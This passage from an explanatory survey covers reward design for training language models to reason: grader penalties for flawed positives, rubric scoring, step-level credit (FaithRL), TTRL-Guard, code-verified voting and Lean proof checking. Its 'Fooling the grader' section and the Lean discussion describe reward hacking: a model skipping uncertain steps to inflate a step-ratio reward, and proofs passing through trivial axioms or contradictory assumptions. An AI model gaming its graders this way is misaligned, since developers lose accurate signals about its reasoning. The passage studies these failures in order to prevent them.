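Ding and colleagues still check answers against an answer key, but they add a grader that looks for flawed reasoning behind correct answers. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer and reasoning are both correct, −1 if its answer is wrong, and 1 − λ if it is a flawed positive, meaning a correct answer with flawed reasoning. The penalty λ is 1 by default, so a flawed positive gets a reward of 0.

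Whether 0 counts as good or bad depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward. If a share α of the rollouts is fully correct and a share β is wrong, the mean is α − β. With *σ* as the standard deviation, the advantage of a flawed positive is

$$A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\sigma}$$

Training therefore encourages flawed positives as long as wrong answers outnumber fully correct ones, and discourages them afterward. For other values of λ, the switch happens when α/β passes 2/λ − 1. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight with two flawed positives.

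| Fully correct, flawed, wrong | Fully correct | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3, 2, 3 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 5, 2, 1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 6, 2, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | |

The second row is the earlier triangle group, in which grading with an answer key gave the area formula an advantage of +0.77. The last row matters most for entrenched errors. Grading with an answer key would give this group no training signal, so its flaws would remain. The penalty restores a signal, but only if some rollouts are valid. If all eight use the area formula, they all earn 0 and the group still provides no signal.

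Qwen3-32B was too slow to grade every rollout, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller grader from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its training labels came from Qwen3-32B, which had to locate the first error at the same step in three separate attempts. The grader earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If it correctly judged a solution flawed but chose the wrong step as the first error, it lost a fraction of a point. For example, it lost 0.3 for choosing step 7 when the first error in a ten-step solution was at step 4. This penalty discouraged correct verdicts reached by luck, which are similar to flawed positives in the solutions being graded.

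On FlawedPositiveBench, the grader's precision rose from 69.4% to 87.5%, while its recall fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. If the benchmark is the size assumed earlier, the share of sound solutions it wrongly flagged fell from about 19% to 6%. At the new error rates, a sound solution would receive an average reward of 0.94 and a flawed positive 0.09.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty, keeping the other settings the same.

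| Test | Accuracy, without → with | Flawed share of right answers, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% |

Qwen3-32B measured the shares of flawed reasoning and had also labeled the grader's training data, so any flaw it habitually overlooks would go unpenalized in training and uncounted in the results. In the small manual check mentioned earlier, the researchers found flaws in the reasoning for 15 of 60 right answers without the penalty and 9 of 60 with it, a difference that chance could explain. The penalty had little effect on the multiple-choice test, where guessing is easiest.

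A harsher penalty might work better. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 without a penalty, 36.8 with the default penalty, and 39.6 with a penalty large enough to discourage flawed positives once fully correct rollouts were half as common as wrong ones. Flawed positives help a weak model at first, but the default penalty may start discouraging them too late.

### Scoring the whole solution against a rubric

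Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a grading rubric for each problem. The example it was given, for a proof that a quadrilateral is a square, assigns most of the points to verifying the necessary properties. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal cannot earn all of those points, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. The rubrics had to accept any valid method and require an explicit link between steps, which a miracle step lacks.

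Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. They used its predictions as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base, and compared the result with the same base model trained on the same problems but rewarded only for right answers. The verified AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the number of miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Cases of neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118.

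One problem illustrates the change. A process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model trained on answers counted each reflection or shift as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because any two rounds cancel out. The model trained with rubrics worked out that two rounds cancel and used this to solve the problem. It then made a much less serious error while checking its answer.

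Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, so its grading needed an independent check. Human annotators found flaws in 304 solutions that reached the right answer, and Gemini missed the flaws in only 9 of them. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound, and the rate was nearly the same for both models. Gemini therefore seems strict but not biased toward the rubric-trained model.

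The improvement looks smaller in the annotators' counts, however. Annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 right answers from the answer-trained model and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one. If these samples are representative, the flawed share fell only from 38% to 33%. The verified score could still rise sharply, because it requires only one valid solution in 1,024 attempts at a problem. The count of miracle steps also leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, and this reward is least able to discourage those.

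Rubrics written by a much stronger model also contain knowledge that an answer key does not. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of having Gemini as a teacher.

### Giving credit only to supported steps

A penalty or rubric score still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns credit step by step when a model answers questions from a set of documents. It defines a step as faithful if the required evidence supports it, a definition closer to validity than to faithfulness as defined earlier.

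A verifier gives step *j* a value *v*ⱼ of 1 if the evidence supports it and 0 if not. Training then multiplies the rollout's advantage *A* by a weight for that step. In the setting that worked best, the weight is

$$M_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } A>0\\ 1-v_j & \text{if } A\le 0\end{cases}$$

With the advantages from the triangle group, a supported step in a successful rollout would keep its +0.77, while an unsupported one would get 0. In a failed rollout, an unsupported step would keep its −1.29 and a supported one would get 0, so training would no longer punish good partial work. But training would not punish an unsupported step in a successful rollout either, so a false rule that always gave right answers would lose its reward without directly being made less likely.

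Gui and colleagues also changed the reward for the final answer to discourage guessing. Some questions lacked a necessary document, and the right response to these was "I don't know". A right response earns *y*₀, the share of wrong answers before training. An unnecessary refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *x*₀, the share of right responses before training. For a model that starts with 54% right and 33% wrong, guessing on an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess is more than 62% likely to be right. If right answers earned 1 and everything else 0, this would be true of any guess with some chance of being right.

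The table compares FaithRL with ordinary GRPO and with TruthRL, another method that penalizes wrong answers. It gives averages over three sets of questions, with responses scored against known answers.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, right / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.7% / 16.1% | 82.8% / 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% / 13.1% | 82.2% / 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% / 9.8% | 82.4% / 7.3% |

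For Qwen, most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new answer reward. Used alone, this reward lowered wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, but correct answers also fell, to 79.8%. Adding the step weights recovered most of that loss and reduced wrong answers further.

During training, FaithRL raised the share of Qwen's steps that had the required support from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful increase. Because FaithRL rewards this property directly, mathematics problems outside its training data are a better test. On those problems, a language model compared each sentence with a reference solution, and the improvement was only 6.5 points. FaithRL also needs a list of the evidence required for each training question, which few datasets have.

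### Slowing down an unsafe majority

When the reward comes from a vote, developers cannot penalize right answers reached through flawed reasoning, because they do not know which answers are right. Lin and colleagues instead use the flip rate to decide when to trust the vote less. Their method, TTRL-Guard, changes the training in three ways.

The more often the winning answer to a problem changes, the more TTRL-Guard shrinks the update for that problem. The scaling has to apply to the update itself, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel any factor applied to all the rewards in a group.

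During the same period, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small reward. Suppose 26 of 64 rollouts on the triangle problem give the wrong answer, 34, and 22 give the right answer, 30. The right answer has more than the required 16 votes, so it earns the small reward instead of receiving only negative advantages.

Once the vote on a contested problem settles, TTRL-Guard randomly skips some updates on that problem, with skips limited to a quarter of the problems at each step. It continues to monitor these problems in case the vote changes again.

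Like the flip-rate alarm, these changes do not depend on which answer is right, so TTRL-Guard would protect a wrong runner-up just as it would a correct one. But it can stop a small early lead from quickly becoming a certainty.

Lin and colleagues compared TTRL-Guard with ordinary majority voting on four mathematics benchmarks, using answer keys only for evaluation. Switching from majority voting to TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. It also reduced the share of problems that the Llama model got worse at from 60.2% to 28.0%. SCOPE, which weights votes by the model's confidence in each step, had slightly higher average accuracy on the Llama model, at 29.6%.

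About two thirds of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came from the 2025 AIME, where its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. That exam has only 30 problems, so with four attempts at each, the increase is about ten more right answers. TTRL-Guard also does not check the reasoning, so it does nothing about a majority that gets the right perimeter from the area formula.

### Fooling the grader

Adding a grader gives the model something new to exploit. Ding and colleagues saw this when they rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The model learned to skip any step it wasn't very confident in, and accuracy rose at first and then stalled. Under this reward, a ten-step solution with an error at step 8 scores 0.7. If the model leaves out the last three steps and jumps to the answer, it can score 1, provided the grader accepts the jump.

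Rubrics can fail too. In the tests by Mang and colleagues, 98.2% of solutions with a rubric score of 0 were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those with a perfect 10. The researchers also warn that because their scorer stays fixed while the policy changes, it may undervalue new but valid arguments.

A grader can also share the model's errors. Ding and colleagues kept only the labels for which Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict three times. This filter removes inconsistent verdicts but keeps any mistake that Qwen3-32B makes every time, and the smaller grader then learns that mistake as the correct verdict.

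One answer to these objections is to let the grader only reduce the reward for right answers, as Ding and colleagues do. A flawed positive that the grader misses earns 1, as it would have with the answer key alone, and a wrong answer earns −1 however persuasive it is. The remaining danger is that the grader wrongly flags valid solutions and lowers their reward. A rubric score that replaces the answer key lacks this limit, so a wrong answer with convincing steps can still earn points.

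Another approach is to give the grader information that the solver lacks. For questions about images, Lu and colleagues gave the grader a complete reference solution. They tested two graders on 30,000 flawed positives and measured how many each rejected.

| Information given to the grader | 32-billion-parameter grader | 235-billion-parameter grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct answer | 50.0% | 54.6% |
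| Full reference solution | 82.0% | 82.1% |

With a reference solution, the smaller grader did as well as the larger one. But this test favors the method, because it included only solutions that the smaller grader had already rejected during training, when it also had the reference. The grader accepted 18% of them when it judged them again, so its verdicts were not very stable. The test also contained no sound solutions, so it could not measure how often the grader rejected sound solutions by mistake.

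The training results are more convincing. When Lu and colleagues gave the grader only the final answer instead of the full solution, the trained model's average score on eight tests fell from 66.7 to 64.7. Its We-Math score fell from 64.5 to 58.2.

The grader model wrote the reference solutions itself, choosing from its solutions that had right answers, so a reference could also be a flawed positive. If a reference used the area formula to find the perimeter, the grader might approve every rollout that did the same. Human-written solutions would reduce this risk but cost more. Another defense is to retrain the grader as the solver changes, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did, but this helps only if someone or something can identify the new errors.

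Lu and colleagues also reintroduced a risk from STaR. When every attempt at a question failed, the grader described the mistakes and the model tried again. If it succeeded, they kept the new solution for training but deleted the description. This recovered right answers to 8.56% of the questions. Unlike in STaR, the model saw a list of mistakes instead of the bare answer, but the grader wrote that list with the full solution in view, so the list could reveal more than intended.

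### Checking votes with code

He and colleagues argue that the most promising rewards come from checks outside the model, such as running a program. For example, finding the integral of a function can be difficult, but a computer can test a proposed answer with little computation by evaluating it at several points. Such a check does not become less reliable as the model improves, but it can be incomplete, like the weak program tests in Zhang's experiment.

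Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used code to improve majority voting. A language model turns the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, *v*ᵢ is 1, and the rollout counts as ω votes instead of one:

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a], \qquad w_i = 1+(\omega-1)v_i$$

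Suppose again that 26 rollouts give the wrong answer, 34, and 22 give the right answer, 30, and that a verified rollout counts twice. If the code confirms 6 of the wrong rollouts and 14 of the right ones, the right answer wins the weighted vote 36 to 32. If it confirms both answers equally often, the wrong answer still wins.

The second outcome is likely when the error is a misconception. A program that follows the solution that gives the third side as 17 will calculate 5 + 12 + 17 and confirm 34. Running the program catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong formula. To catch a wrong formula, the verifying model has to write a program that solves the original problem, and it may have the same misconception.

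Liao and colleagues compared their method with majority voting on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, scoring both against answer keys. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8%. The gains on MATH-500, 1.1 to 2.2 points, were within the usual variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gain was 0.2 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 2.0 on the hardest, as one would expect if majority votes on easy problems were already mostly right.

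### What a proof checker certifies

A proof assistant such as Lean can check every inference. The model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the assumptions, the axioms and the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from those assumptions and axioms. He and colleagues note that a proof may take a mathematician years to find but only seconds to check in Lean. They cite AlphaProof, which trained on millions of mathematical problems automatically translated into formal language.

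Checking formal proofs removes the main weakness of an answer key. An invalid proof has essentially no chance of being rewarded, as long as the developer also blocks loopholes such as adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.

But the certificate applies only to the statement as written. Suppose a model translates the triangle problem as "if the third side is 17, then 5 + 12 plus the third side is 34". Lean will accept a proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption. The error is now in the assumption, which Lean does not check. Contradictory assumptions are worse. No right triangle has sides of 5, 12 and 17, so a model that assumes one exists can prove any perimeter.

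Small differences in notation can also change a statement's meaning. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so ½ × 5 × 12 comes out as 0 if the model treats every number as a natural number. If a model writes its own statements and earns a reward for each proof, training may favor statements that are easy to prove over accurate translations. Developers can prevent this by fixing the statements in advance and having people compare them with the original problems. In the certified logic puzzles described earlier, an inference could likewise be valid even if the translation was wrong.

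A valid proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying prose is sound. A reasoning model might write that any triangle's perimeter equals its area, then use one of Lean's automatic procedures to prove that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. The formal proof is correct, but if the reward covers the whole rollout, GRPO gives the false sentence the same positive advantage as the proof. To avoid reinforcing that sentence, a developer would have to exclude the prose from the update or check each written step against a formal one.

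### Fields without an outside check

In law, medicine or history, a program can usually check only part of an argument. It can confirm the arithmetic in a drug dose, but not whether the drug is right for the patient. It can find a quotation in a document, but not determine whether the quotation supports the conclusion. Rewarding only the parts a program can check may also teach a model to avoid the rest, much as the step-ratio reward taught a model to skip uncertain steps.

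FaithRL's approach can help when people know which documents an answer requires. For more open-ended questions, someone has to decide what counts as relevant evidence, and that judgment becomes part of the training.

Rubrics may be the most practical option, but the experiment by Mang and colleagues relied on an answer key, which these fields often lack. Before writing rubrics, they discarded the problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the key, about a tenth of their sample. Without a key, developers cannot identify the questions that the rubric writer misunderstands. They would need experts to write or review the rubrics, and those experts would need enough time and access to the sources to judge a sample of the resulting arguments. If the experts share the model's mistake, the rubric will still reward it.
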